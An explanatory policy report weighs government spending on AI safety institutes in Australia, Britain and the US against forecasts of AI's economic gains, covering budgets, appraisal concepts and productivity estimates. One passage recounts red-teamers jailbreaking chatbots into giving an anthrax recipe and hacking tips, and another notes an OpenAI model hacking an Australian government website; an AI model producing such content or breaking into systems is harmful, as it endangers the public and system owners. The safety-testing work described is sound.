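# Is Government Spending on AI Safety Justified by AI's Projected Economic Gains?

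## What does it mean to weigh AI safety budgets against AI's expected gains?

Public AI safety spending is government money for testing AI systems, researching how to make them safe and secure, setting standards, and preparing for harm that AI could cause. Its best-known recipients are AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. Britain and the United States set up the first ones in 2023, and other countries have followed, including Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

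The budgets of these bodies are small compared with forecasts of what AI will add to the economy, and people who want larger budgets often point this out. Whether the comparison justifies the spending is a question for policy appraisal, which assesses whether a public measure is worth its cost. Appraisers need to estimate what the spending changes, which is much harder than finding the size of the budget or a forecast of AI's gains.

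### Chaney's argument, claim by claim

In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an article in the online journal Pearls and Irritations, Australian federal MP Kate Chaney (2026) asked the government to spend up to A$100 million a year on its AI Safety Institute. The government had announced the institute in November 2025 and given it about A$30 million over four years. Chaney concluded that the business case was clear, comparing the A$100 million with a federal budget of A$735 billion and with estimates that AI could contribute up to A$115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030.

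Her argument combines four claims: the spending is small, the expected gains are large, the institute helps to achieve those gains, and it reduces harm.

The A$100 million a year that Chaney asked for is about 0.014 per cent of the A$735 billion budget, a share she called "a rounding error" in Pearls and Irritations. It is also about thirteen times the institute's present funding of A$7.5 million a year (A$30 million over four years). If the forecast can be trusted, AI's gain of A$115 billion is 1,150 times the A$100 million. But the share of the budget and the forecast gain would be the same if the government spent the money on repainting post boxes, so neither figure shows what spending it on AI safety would achieve. Only the claims about securing the gain and reducing harm address that.

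Chaney suggested several ways an expert institute could help Australia gain economically from AI. She feared that regulators without technical advice may be too cautious and accidentally crush a young industry, and said an institute would help them write proportionate rules. Businesses that test AI systems and check their compliance tend to gather where oversight is credible, so Australia could attract some of that work. A country with a respected institute can also help shape global standards instead of adapting to them later. These mechanisms are plausible, but she gave no measurements for them, and the effect on regulators could run the other way. Officials who don't understand a technology sometimes leave it alone, in which case a good institute would lead to more regulation. The closest she came to evidence was her report that AI developers she had spoken to respect the British institute.

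Chaney named several harms: weakened cyber security, scams, misinformation and damage to children's mental health and development. Her main example was Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic did not release publicly in April 2026 because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. Chaney attributed this access to Britain's much larger funding and complained that Australia had no similar chance. She may be right, but testing a model helps prevent hacks only if somebody acts on the results.

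### The same argument in London and Washington

The British government made a stronger-sounding version of the case on 24 October 2026, four days before its Budget. In *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury wrote that AI's economic opportunities "will only be realised if" critical infrastructure, public services and businesses are resilient to cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. It claimed that its package, including an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute, would strengthen Britain's ability to manage those risks, give investors confidence and help drive adoption.

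"Only if" seems nearer the truth when read loosely, to mean that a more resilient country keeps more of the gains. Read strictly, it means there are no gains without resilience, which cannot be quite right, because the Treasury's own announcement lists gains that have already arrived. Clinicians in the National Health Service use AI to help analyse more than 210,000 chest X-rays a month, and the Treasury credits this with an 11.5 per cent increase in suspected lung cancer cases identified within 24 hours. On the looser reading, the question is how much more resilience the package buys and how much more gain follows, rather than whether Britain needs resilience. The same question would remain even if some resilience were necessary for any gains, because the value of adding more would depend on how much Britain already has.

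The government had used similar wording in early 2025, when it renamed its institute. The responsible minister first described the prosperity that AI would bring, then told UK Parliament that "none of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks". By October 2026, there was more evidence of those risks. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that governments and companies around the world had shut down websites two days before the Treasury's announcement, after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

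US officials tend to make the same point in terms of confidence and standards. In February 2026 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched a programme of standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as writing code or managing email on their own. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST warned that without confidence in agents' reliability, and without common ways for them to work together, innovators may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". By writing "may", NIST was more cautious than the Treasury, which wrote "only". In January Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, had told a House hearing that good standards from CAISI and NIST would spread AI across many industries, as reported in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently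 Establish CAISI*.

### What an AI safety institute does

Australia's AI Safety Institute, in *About us*, lists three goals: to test new AI models and applications, to support regulators and agencies in responding to AI harms, and to shape AI development and international governance in Australia's interests. The most detailed picture of the testing comes from the British institute, four of whose experts The New York Times watched as they tried to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. When the chatbot refused, the experts used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same red team, a group that simulates attacks, got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. The team passes such results to the company, which tries to fix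 the weakness and reports back.

Besides misuse, the AI Security Institute studies how reliably AI systems behave as intended, how people could oversee systems that do not, and whether a system could copy itself or manipulate people. Its American counterpart began with similar work. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025) describes August 2024 agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. That November, the institute published tests of an Anthropic model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of its safeguards, which the testers bypassed using publicly known methods.

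Neither the British nor the American institute can regulate. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, no one in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. The British institute seems to have more influence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents for recent models list several vulnerabilities that it found, and none from CAISI. The institutes' lack of power matters a good deal for an appraisal, because the benefit of a test depends on someone else's decision, such as a company repairing a model, a ministry changing a rule or a buyer choosing a different product.

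### The vocabulary of appraisal

A set of traffic lights is enough to explain the terms that economists use for such questions. Suppose a town has a junction with six crashes a year, and that lights would cost £200,000 and last ten years. (The figures are invented.)

The council installs the lights and crashes fall to three a year. A bypass opened at the same time and would have cut crashes to four a year on its own, so the lights caused only part of the drop. Those four crashes are the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the spending. It has to be estimated because nobody can observe it. The lights prevent one crash a year compared with the counterfactual, or ten over their life.

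*Cost-effectiveness* is the cost of one unit of a result, here £20,000 per crash avoided. The council can use it to compare lights with speed bumps without putting a price on a crash, but without that price it can't tell whether £20,000 is too much. *Cost-benefit analysis* values all the effects in money, including unwelcome ones. If a crash costs £30,000 in treatment, repairs and lost work, and drivers waste £5,000 worth of time a year at red lights, the lights bring a net £25,000 a year, or £250,000 over ten years, at a cost of £200,000.

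Most of that £250,000 comes in later years, and appraisers give later benefits less weight than present ones, a practice called *discounting*. At a rate of 3 per cent, a benefit B that arrives in t years counts today as B / 1.03^t, so the tenth year's £25,000 counts as about £18,600. The discounted benefits over ten years total about £213,000, which only just exceeds the lights' cost. If the council had ignored the bypass and credited the lights with preventing three crashes a year, it would have put the benefit at about £725,000.

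Now the council considers a second set of lights, at the same price, for a quieter junction where they would prevent only two crashes in ten years. The *marginal effect*, the change the next unit of money produces, is one crash avoided per £100,000. The average over both sets is about £33,000 per crash, which makes the second set look like a better purchase than it would be.

Finally, lights make the junction safer for everyone who passes, whether or not they paid. That makes them a *public good*, which private buyers provide too little of because each gets only a small share of the benefit. This is the usual reason for the council to step in. None of these calculations used the value of the trade that passes through the town.

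Most of these terms apply readily to Chaney's request. Test results are close to a public good. Brookings points out that NIST has ranked facial recognition programs by accuracy since 2017, and any buyer can use the rankings. But people in other countries can use test results too. The British institute released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and Australians could read them. The counterfactual for an Australian test therefore already includes the British test, so the Australian test is worth funding only if what it adds justifies its cost. It might add advice fitted to Australian law or a second check on the model.

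The counterfactual has also changed since Chaney wrote. About six months later, in November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that companies will have to notify the government of security incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models. If the law gives testers access to the models, Australia no longer needs a large budget to gain that access through reputation. But someone will have to do the evaluations, so the law could also make skilled staff more valuable.

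The marginal effect is that of the extra A$92.5 million a year, because A$7.5 million of the A$100 million is already in place. Nobody seems to know what that increase would buy. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes the US Republican congressman Jay Obernolte's view that CAISI will need a similar number of US dollars, "closer to $100 million a year". He had proposed that amount as an amendment to his own bill but withdrew it because he could not say exactly what CAISI would need.

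### Three ways in which the spending could pay

Public AI safety spending could raise adoption, prevent ordinary losses or lower the risk of catastrophe.

The adoption argument for safety spending is that people will use AI more if they trust it. Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, has called a shortage of trust the greatest single threat to his country's success with AI. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption, and said that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, "tackles this head-on". If he is right, safety work makes systems more trustworthy, people notice, and they use AI more. The benefit is then the part of the projected gain that depends on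 the spending, so a forecast like the A$115 billion enters the calculation directly. However, each step could fail. For example, the British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and such news might well put people off using AI.

Ordinary losses are those from which a country recovers, such as fraud, stolen data or a week-long outage of a hospital's computers. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had hacked an Australian government website, though the information it reached was not sensitive personal data. Subtracting such losses from the projected gain gives the net gain, which is what the country keeps. The losses also fall on people who get nothing from AI, since someone can use AI to attack a hospital that doesn't use it. Preventing them can therefore be worth paying for even if the productivity forecast is far too high.

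The British institute's original concern was catastrophe. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls for a larger CAISI on similar grounds, warning that unmanaged catastrophic risks could undermine the ability to reap AI's benefits. In a simple model, the benefit of safety spending is the reduction in the probability of a disaster multiplied by the size of the loss. If a measure cuts the chance of a A$1 trillion loss by one in ten thousand, its expected benefit is A$100 million. Both inputs are very hard to know. The reduction in probability is hard to measure because success means nothing happens, and a loss on this scale would include deaths, which output forecasts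 leave out.

The benefits can overlap, so an appraisal that adds them up should not count the same money twice. If a bank avoids a hack and its customers keep using its AI service, the profit the bank would otherwise have lost can count as a prevented loss or as a benefit of adoption, but not both.

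## How much do governments spend on AI safety, and compared with what?

It takes some effort to establish how much governments spend on AI safety. Press reports put the budget of Britain's AI safety institute at £240 million or £66 million, and that of its American counterpart at $10 million or $15 million. All four figures are correct, but they cover different periods and different funds.

### What the institutes receive

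The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans for the years to 2029/30, DSIT (2025) set aside £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million, or 9 per cent less, for each of the next four years. The £240 million is the total for those four years, and DSIT described it in a footnote as money to maintain current operations. With inflation at 2 per cent a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy only what about £57 million buys in 2026/27.

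On annual figures, Britain's £66 million (about $88 million) was roughly six times the American $15 million. The Indian newspaper Mint reported that the British institute got £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American equivalent gets $10 million a year. Comparing the £240 million (about $320 million at the exchange rate of October 2026) with the $10 million would wrongly suggest that Britain spends over thirty times as much as the United States.

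In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute but did not say how many years the money covers, so the institute's rate of growth is unknown. The same announcement gives three years for the £23 million going to a new AI Economics Institute. The AI Security Institute's annual budget would rise to £100 million if it spread the extra money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, or to £180 million for a single year if it spent everything in that year.

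The two American figures differ because of a loan, according to a costing by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, the year that ended in September 2026. CAISI also had a $10 million loan to cover fiscal 2025 and 2026 together, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to government technology. Adding half of the loan to the appropriation gives about $15 million. The $10 million figure leaves out the loan, so it understates what CAISI could spend that year but better reflects the funding it can count on. For fiscal 2027 the president asked Congress for $27 million, with $11 million as a base and $16 million for faster testing of new models, evaluations of Chinese systems and assessments of AI progress.

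| Body | Amount | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | Planned research budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year, £240 million in all | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Maintaining current operations |
| UK AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Announced October 2026 without a period | Testing, research and technical standards |
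| US CAISI | About $15 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation plus half of a two-year loan |
| US CAISI | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | The president's request to Congress |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$30 million, about A$7.5 million a year | Four years | The institute's initial funding |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million, C$10 million a year | Five years, announced in 2024 | The institute's initial funding |
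| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million | Announced in 2022 | The research centre that later became the institute |

Some of these rows are less comparable than they look. Singapore gave the job to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. The S$50 million dates from two years earlier and was for research on trustworthy digital technology in general, so part of it paid for work other than testing AI models.

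The European Union and Japan don't fit into such a table because any budget estimate for the EU AI Office or Japan's institute depends on how much of its parent organization's costs one assigns to AI safety. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. It enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models and also promotes the use of AI. A public information technology agency hosts Japan's institute, which relies on several ministries for help.

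CAISI's budget similarly leaves out some of what the United States spends on AI safety. IFP expects CAISI to work with other agencies, such as the Department of Energy, to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The cost of the experts those agencies lend does not appear in CAISI's budget.

### How the definition changes the total

The £120 million for the British institute was one item in a larger package. The biggest item was a £165 million biosecurity initiative, of which £100 million will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. A National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to defend British networks, gets £60 million. The National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, gets £70 million.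 The rest of the package supports British AI companies, chip design, research on AI's economic effects and local projects to spread the use of AI.

Not all of this is AI safety spending, since the total includes a chip design academy and a prize for AI that solves problems in healthcare. Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) counted the full amount as security funding in its headline, but the Reuters report below it more carefully described the roughly £600 million as "largely geared towards" defence against threats from AI.

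Other counts were narrower. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up ten items and got £621 million, including £415 million for the institute, biosecurity and the two cyber programmes. It noted that the government had not published such a total. After the Budget on 28 October, *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade body techUK, reached the same £415 million for security, but by then the whole AI package had grown to over £700 million.

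The Budget also contained money for security that neither count lists. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), £40 million will set up a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue, and £154 million will strengthen cyber defences. The £154 million may well include the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre, so adding it to the £415 million would risk counting the same money twice. If the £40 million is separate, the possible totals run like this:

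| What counts as AI safety | Total |
|---|---|
| The AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| The institute and the agentic security unit | £160 million |
| The institute, biosecurity, the Cyber Shield and the NERV Centre | £415 million |
| Those four and the agentic security unit | £455 million |
| All ten items in EconoTimes' sum | £621 million |
| The whole AI package, as techUK counted it after the Budget | Over £700 million |

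The largest total for the package is more than five times the smallest, so the ratio of the package to AI's projected gain can vary that much depending on which total is used, even with the same forecast.

Testing AI models and investigating rogue agents are AI safety work on any definition. Biosecurity and cyber defence are harder to classify because they also protect against threats that don't involve AI. Disease surveillance would help against a natural epidemic as well as one started with AI's help, and closing a hole in a hospital's network keeps out human hackers too. The government would presumably have spent something on both even if AI posed no danger.

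Spending on biosecurity and the Cyber Shield could count as AI safety spending, since preparing for AI-caused harm is part of AI safety, but there is also a case for leaving it out. An appraisal can use either definition if it applies the same one to costs and benefits. If it includes the full £165 million for biosecurity, it should also include the benefit of stopping natural epidemics, which the money helps to do. An appraisal of only the £120 million for the institute can't count attacks blocked by the Cyber Shield as a benefit.

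Smaller items raise the same difficulty. The package includes £60 million to buy research and development from British AI companies. HM Treasury says the money will go to the health and care system and to "AI security, assurance and safe adoption", but doesn't say how much each will get. (Assurance means checking that an AI system does what its supplier claims.) In April the UK government (2026) had promised £90 million over three years to help organisations, including small businesses, withstand cyber attacks, only some of which will involve AI.

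OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, along with other support. EconoTimes noted that the support consists of resources and services rather than cash, and the laboratory can't pay biologists with model credits. Adding this support to the public money would more than double the size of the biosecurity initiative, at no cost to the taxpayer, but the £200 million figure would overstate the credits' value if the laboratory would never have bought that many.

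### What it would cost to equip CAISI

Governments may budget more or less for AI safety than the work requires. IFP estimated that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out the tasks the Trump administration had given it, mostly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. IFP estimated the staff, computing and contracts needed for each task after speaking to members of leading organisations that evaluate AI, and compared its staffing figures with those of similar bodies, including the British institute.

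The tasks fall into four groups:

- bringing AI experts into government, at $3.5 million
- developing tests and standards, at $24.6 million
- monitoring the field and running the tests, at $13.7 million
- sharing the findings, shaping international standards and working with industry, at $10.2 million

That comes to $52 million. The remaining $32 million pays for leadership and support staff, overheads (10 per cent of salaries), outside contracts (10 per cent of the combined cost of staff and overheads) and computing (8 per cent of the same combined cost).

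Most of the money is for staff. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, at the top of the main federal pay scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which comes to about $350,000 per employee. The percentages imply that $84 million pays for roughly 185 people and a little under $6 million of computing.

The estimate is therefore much more sensitive to pay than to computing. Doubling the computing would add about 7 per cent to the total, but paying a fifth more to attract staff would add a fifth, because the other items are percentages of the wage bill. IFP concedes that its flat salary is too low for senior technical staff and too high for administrators. The number of staff is also a matter of judgement. Once CAISI has built a set of tests, it can use them for years, so some engineers could later move to other work. But detecting hidden backdoors in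 AI models is an unsolved research problem that could occupy many more people than the estimate allows. Perhaps this is why IFP writes "at least $84 million" in its summary and "up to $84M" in its appendix.

It also estimated that a smaller version would cost $26 million, close to the president's request for 2027. The smaller CAISI would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards. It would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies or to help set up a planned clearing house where banks and utilities would report AI-enabled attacks so that others could protect themselves.

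This list of tasks and their costs partly answers Obernolte's question about what exactly CAISI would need. But the Action Plan recommends the tasks and does not require them, and IFP does not estimate what the country would gain from each one.

It does call the $84 million "an exceptional return on investment", on the grounds that the sum is about the price of one F-35A fighter jet. But comparing two costs doesn't show what the spending would return. The comparison also sets a yearly expense against a single purchase. The jet's price is its flyaway cost, roughly what it takes to build one, and the air force can fly it for decades (at further expense). CAISI would need the money every year, so a decade of its work would cost about as much as ten jets.

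IFP also points out that $84 million is less than the Department of War spends in an hour. Both comparisons show only that the United States can easily afford a larger CAISI.

### Shares of the national budget

IFP compares countries by spending as a share of the national budget, the same measure behind Chaney's "rounding error." It says the United States would spend $850 million a year on testing AI if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as Britain does. That seems too high. Total British public spending is around £1.3 trillion a year and American federal spending is around $7 trillion, so the equivalent of Britain's £66 million would be about $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower definition of the British budget, but it does not show its calculation.

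Even a correct figure would be a weak argument for spending that much. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon takes much the same staff and computing in Australia as in the United States, so a small country has to devote a larger share of its budget to the work than a large one does. Comparing amounts rather than budget shares makes more sense if the institutes do similar work. Britain's £60 million a year is about $80 million, close to what IFP thinks CAISI needs.

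National governments spend much of their budgets on pensions, healthcare and interest on debt, none of which affects how much testing an AI model needs.

### Public money for building and using AI

Another common complaint is that governments spend far more on promoting AI than on making it safe, and in Britain they do. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute's £240 million was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, a share of 12 per cent. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers the same four years and also pays for university courses, a fund to help the public sector adopt AI, and a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research.

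Other sums are larger still. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, will put £1.6 billion directly into AI between 2026 and 2030, according to the UK government. Pinsent Masons reported that the government also pledged up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, over three times the AI Security Institute's four-year budget. The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, has up to £500 million, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025/26. The October 2026 Budget gave the unit a further £140 million, slightly more than the extra money for the institute.

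These figures give some indication of ministers' priorities, but the categories overlap. The research funder's £1.6 billion includes work on behalf of DSIT, and some of it may go to safety research. Scientists could use a public supercomputer to study how AI systems fail. Money for adoption can also pay for security. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* announced in December 2026 that one of the first two contracts from a £180 million procurement programme would help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems. techUK complained that the government's plan for independent checks on AI products had no funding of its own, though the procurement programme now covers assurance.

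There is also no reason to expect the right amount of safety spending to be a fixed proportion of other AI spending. A supercomputer is expensive because of its chips, building and electricity, while the cost of testing depends on how many models need tests and how hard the tests are. If the government cancelled the Edinburgh supercomputer, the institute would have just as much to do.

A closer comparison in the same DSIT plans is Britain's National Measurement System, which maintains the standards for quantities such as mass, time and temperature. It gets £131 million in 2026/27, more than twice the institute's £60 million. Assessing what AI systems can do is also a kind of measurement, but its methods are much less established.

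### What the companies spend

Public AI safety budgets look small next to private investment. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to Dunya News. The British institute's annual £60 million is less than 1 per cent of that, and CAISI's $15 million is about 0.1 per cent.

An institute has to compete for staff with the companies whose models it tests, and IFP says CAISI would need special pay arrangements to attract senior researchers. An institute also can't match the companies' computing power, so it depends on them for access to their models. But company spending is a poor guide to how large an institute should be, because developers spend most of their money on building and running their products, and testing those products doesn't require as much.

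A more informative comparison would be with what AI companies spend on testing and securing their own models. A public institute may be the only body checking the models if the companies neglect this work, and it provides a second check if they already do it well.

### Regulators of other dangerous industries

Aviation, nuclear power and medicines give a better idea of what it costs to check a technology that can kill people. Congress gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission about $944 million for fiscal 2024, or roughly $10 million for each of the country's 94 operating power reactors, though the commission also oversees nuclear fuel, waste and the radioactive materials that hospitals use. CAISI's 2026 appropriation is about the same as the commission's budget per reactor.

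The Food and Drug Administration has about $7 billion a year to regulate food, medicines and medical devices. The Federal Aviation Administration has about $20 billion, but most of that pays for air traffic control. The office that certifies aircraft and inspects airlines gets less than $2 billion, which is under 1 per cent of the roughly $250 billion that American airlines earn in a year.

These agencies cost so much partly because they license products, inspect sites and can keep a reactor, a drug or an aircraft out of use, which takes inspectors and lawyers as well as scientists. CAISI can do none of this, so its budget is closer to a research laboratory's than a regulator's. It would be fairer to compare these agencies with Australia's planned regulator.

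The comparison also assumes that the older regulators' budgets are about right. They may be, but they grew over decades, often after disasters, and critics of nuclear regulation argue that it costs more than it is worth. At most, the comparison shows that governments will pay far more for safety once they accept that an industry is dangerous and give a regulator the power to stop it.

Another difference is that industry pays for much of the older regulators' work. The nuclear commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it oversees, and the Food and Drug Administration gets almost half of its money from fees. AI developers could pay for tests of their models in the same way. That would reduce the cost to taxpayers and change the budget comparisons considerably, but it would hardly change a cost-benefit analysis, which counts the cost of testing no matter who pays.

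## Where do forecasts of AI's economic gains come from, and how reliable are they?

Most of the projected gains in these arguments come from multiplying three estimates by economists: how much of a country's work AI could help with, how much of that work businesses will find it profitable to use AI for, and how much they will save by using it. All three estimates are uncertain, and forecasts of the gain over a decade differ more than tenfold.

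### The task-based method

Economists call this the task-based method because they break each job into tasks and ask which of them AI could do or speed up. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used it in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* to produce one of the lowest well-known forecasts. An appendix to the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), a report by the Australian government's independent economic adviser, breaks down his calculation for the United States over ten years:

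- AI could help with tasks that make up 20 per cent of economic activity.
- Using it is profitable for 23 per cent of those tasks, or 4.6 per cent of all activity.
- It saves 21.5 per cent of the labour that those tasks take.
- Labour makes up 53.5 per cent of their cost, so the overall saving on them is 11.5 per cent.

Multiplying the four inputs gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.215 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0053,

which is a rise of 0.53 per cent in total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital.

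The calculation relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a tenth of the economy becomes 5 per cent more efficient, the economy as a whole becomes 0.5 per cent more efficient. This works well for small changes, but it leaves out later effects, such as new industries or faster scientific research.

The estimate of labour savings comes from experiments on writing and customer service, in which AI saved an average of 27 per cent of the labour. Acemoglu expected AI to save less on harder tasks, so he applied the 27 per cent to about 73 per cent of the affected tasks and assumed 7 per cent for the rest. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images) at 2022 computing prices.

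Errors in the inputs multiply too, so fairly modest disagreements can produce estimates that differ nearly eightfold. If each of the four numbers were a quarter higher, the gain would be 1.3 per cent, and if each were a quarter lower, it would be under 0.2 per cent.

The Productivity Commission thought Acemoglu was too pessimistic in two places, including the share of exposed tasks for which AI is cost-effective, which it raised from 23 to 70 per cent. That figure is halfway between 50 per cent for software that each firm builds for itself and 90 per cent for products that many firms can buy. Computing for AI has been getting about 22 per cent cheaper each year. A chatbot subscription costs around A$40 a month, while a 1 per cent rise in the average Australian worker's productivity is worth A$150 a month.

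The Commission also argued that AI often saves capital as well as labour. If eight programmers can do the work of ten, their employer needs fewer laptops and less office space. The Commission assumed that this happens in half of all cases, which raises the saving on affected tasks from 11.5 to 16.4 per cent. The total gain is then 2.3 per cent, more than four times Acemoglu's.

It also put other economists' forecasts into the same form, including one by Bergeaud, one by Aghion and Bunel, and one by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) summarises the OECD economists' work.

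| Forecast | Region | Share of activity affected | Gain on affected tasks | Rise in total factor productivity over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 4.6% | 11.5% | 0.53% |
| Productivity Commission | Australia | 14% | 16.4% | 2.3% |
| Bergeaud | European Union | 17.2% | 16.8% | 2.9% |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Canada | 19% | 30% | 5.7% |
| Aghion and Bunel | United States | 30% | 22.8% | 6.8% |

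The forecasters disagree more about how much of the economy will use AI than about how much AI will help where people use it. In the table, the shares of activity differ by a factor of more than six, while the gains on affected tasks differ by a factor of less than three. Adoption is also very hard to predict, since it depends on what millions of businesses decide to do.

### Australia's A$115 billion and A$116 billion

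The A$115 billion in Chaney's article comes from *Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (July 2023), by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia. Microsoft sells generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and the Tech Council represents technology companies. The report gives three estimates of what generative AI could add to Australia's annual output in 2030: A$45 billion if businesses adopt it slowly, A$75 billion at a medium pace and A$115 billion if they adopt it fast. Chaney quoted only the highest estimate, though she wrote "up to".

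To get these numbers, the researchers had people and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, classify the tasks in an American database of occupations. They concluded that generative AI could automate 22 per cent of working hours and assist people in another 22 per cent. They assumed that businesses would use it for 13, 21 or 33 per cent of those hours by 2030. The three rates are based on how the internet spread, and assume that generative AI at the end of 2023 was at the stage the internet had reached in 1987, 1990 or 1993.

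The highest adoption rate is 2.5 times the lowest, and the highest gain is 2.6 times the lowest, so the range covers little besides uncertainty about adoption. Some other inputs are rough. About a fifth of the gain comes from better rather than faster work, which the researchers valued by assuming that an hour of work with AI's help is worth 20 per cent more. Another tenth comes from new products, for which they estimated Australia's share of the world market from its share of very large technology start-ups. On the other hand, they assumed that generative AI would be no more capable in 2030 than in 2023, which has already proved wrong.

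The Tech Council confirmed to a New South Wales parliamentary committee that the research had not been peer reviewed. OpenAI still used the number in a 2025 economic blueprint for Australia. In the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025), Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, called OpenAI's supporting evidence thin. He objected that the company expected the gains to spread quickly through the whole economy, when those from computers and the internet had taken decades.

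The Productivity Commission wrote that AI would add A$116 billion to GDP "over the next decade", which is almost identical to the Tech Council's highest figure. The wording is easy to misread as a ten-year total, which would be A$11.6 billion a year, a tenth of the Tech Council's figure.

But the appendix shows that A$116 billion is an annual amount. The Commission divided the 2.3 per cent gain in total factor productivity by labour's 53 per cent share of income to get a rise of about 4.3 per cent in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Australia's GDP was A$2.67 trillion in 2023-24, and 4.3 per cent of that is about A$116 billion. CommBank's *AI can lift Australia's growth, if we're willing to do the hard work* (2026) gives the Commission's estimate as 0.4 percentage points a year, which is consistent with a rise of about 4.3 per cent over ten years. A$116 billion is the extra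 output in the tenth year alone. If the gain built up evenly, the total over the ten years would be about A$640 billion.

The apparent tenfold difference comes from misreading the Commission, but the two forecasts do differ. The Tech Council forecasts a gain of A$115 billion by 2030, from generative AI alone, in the fastest of its three scenarios. The Commission forecasts A$116 billion about five years later, from all kinds of AI, and thinks the true gain will probably be larger. If the Commission's gain built up evenly, it would be about A$58 billion in 2030, between the Tech Council's slow and medium scenarios.

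In August 2026 the consultancy EY published a third forecast of this size, *The economic upside of Artificial Intelligence for Australia*, which projected A$95 billion to A$116 billion by 2036. It does little to confirm the earlier figures, because EY chose productivity assumptions broadly consistent with the Commission's. Its range is narrow only because its low and high scenarios lie 10 per cent either side of its central one. Estimates in the studies the Commission reviewed ranged from 0.5 to 13 per cent.

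### The Chancellor's £140 billion

The British figure comes from Chancellor Rachel Reeves's speech at the AI Adoption Summit in June 2026. She said that the OECD estimated AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points to British productivity growth over the next decade, and that this could mean up to £140 billion of extra output by 2035.

The percentages come from Filippucci and colleagues, who note that their work does not necessarily represent the OECD's official views. The government's explainer for its *AI Skills Boost* programme makes clear that these percentages are annual, meaning labour productivity would grow that much faster every year.

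The OECD economists started from a 30 per cent gain on each task workers do with AI, which was the average of the three experiments with the most precise results. AI could help with 50 to 80 per cent of tasks in fields such as finance and information technology, but only about 10 to 30 per cent in farming, mining and construction. Britain has a lot of finance and professional services, so its forecast is among the highest.

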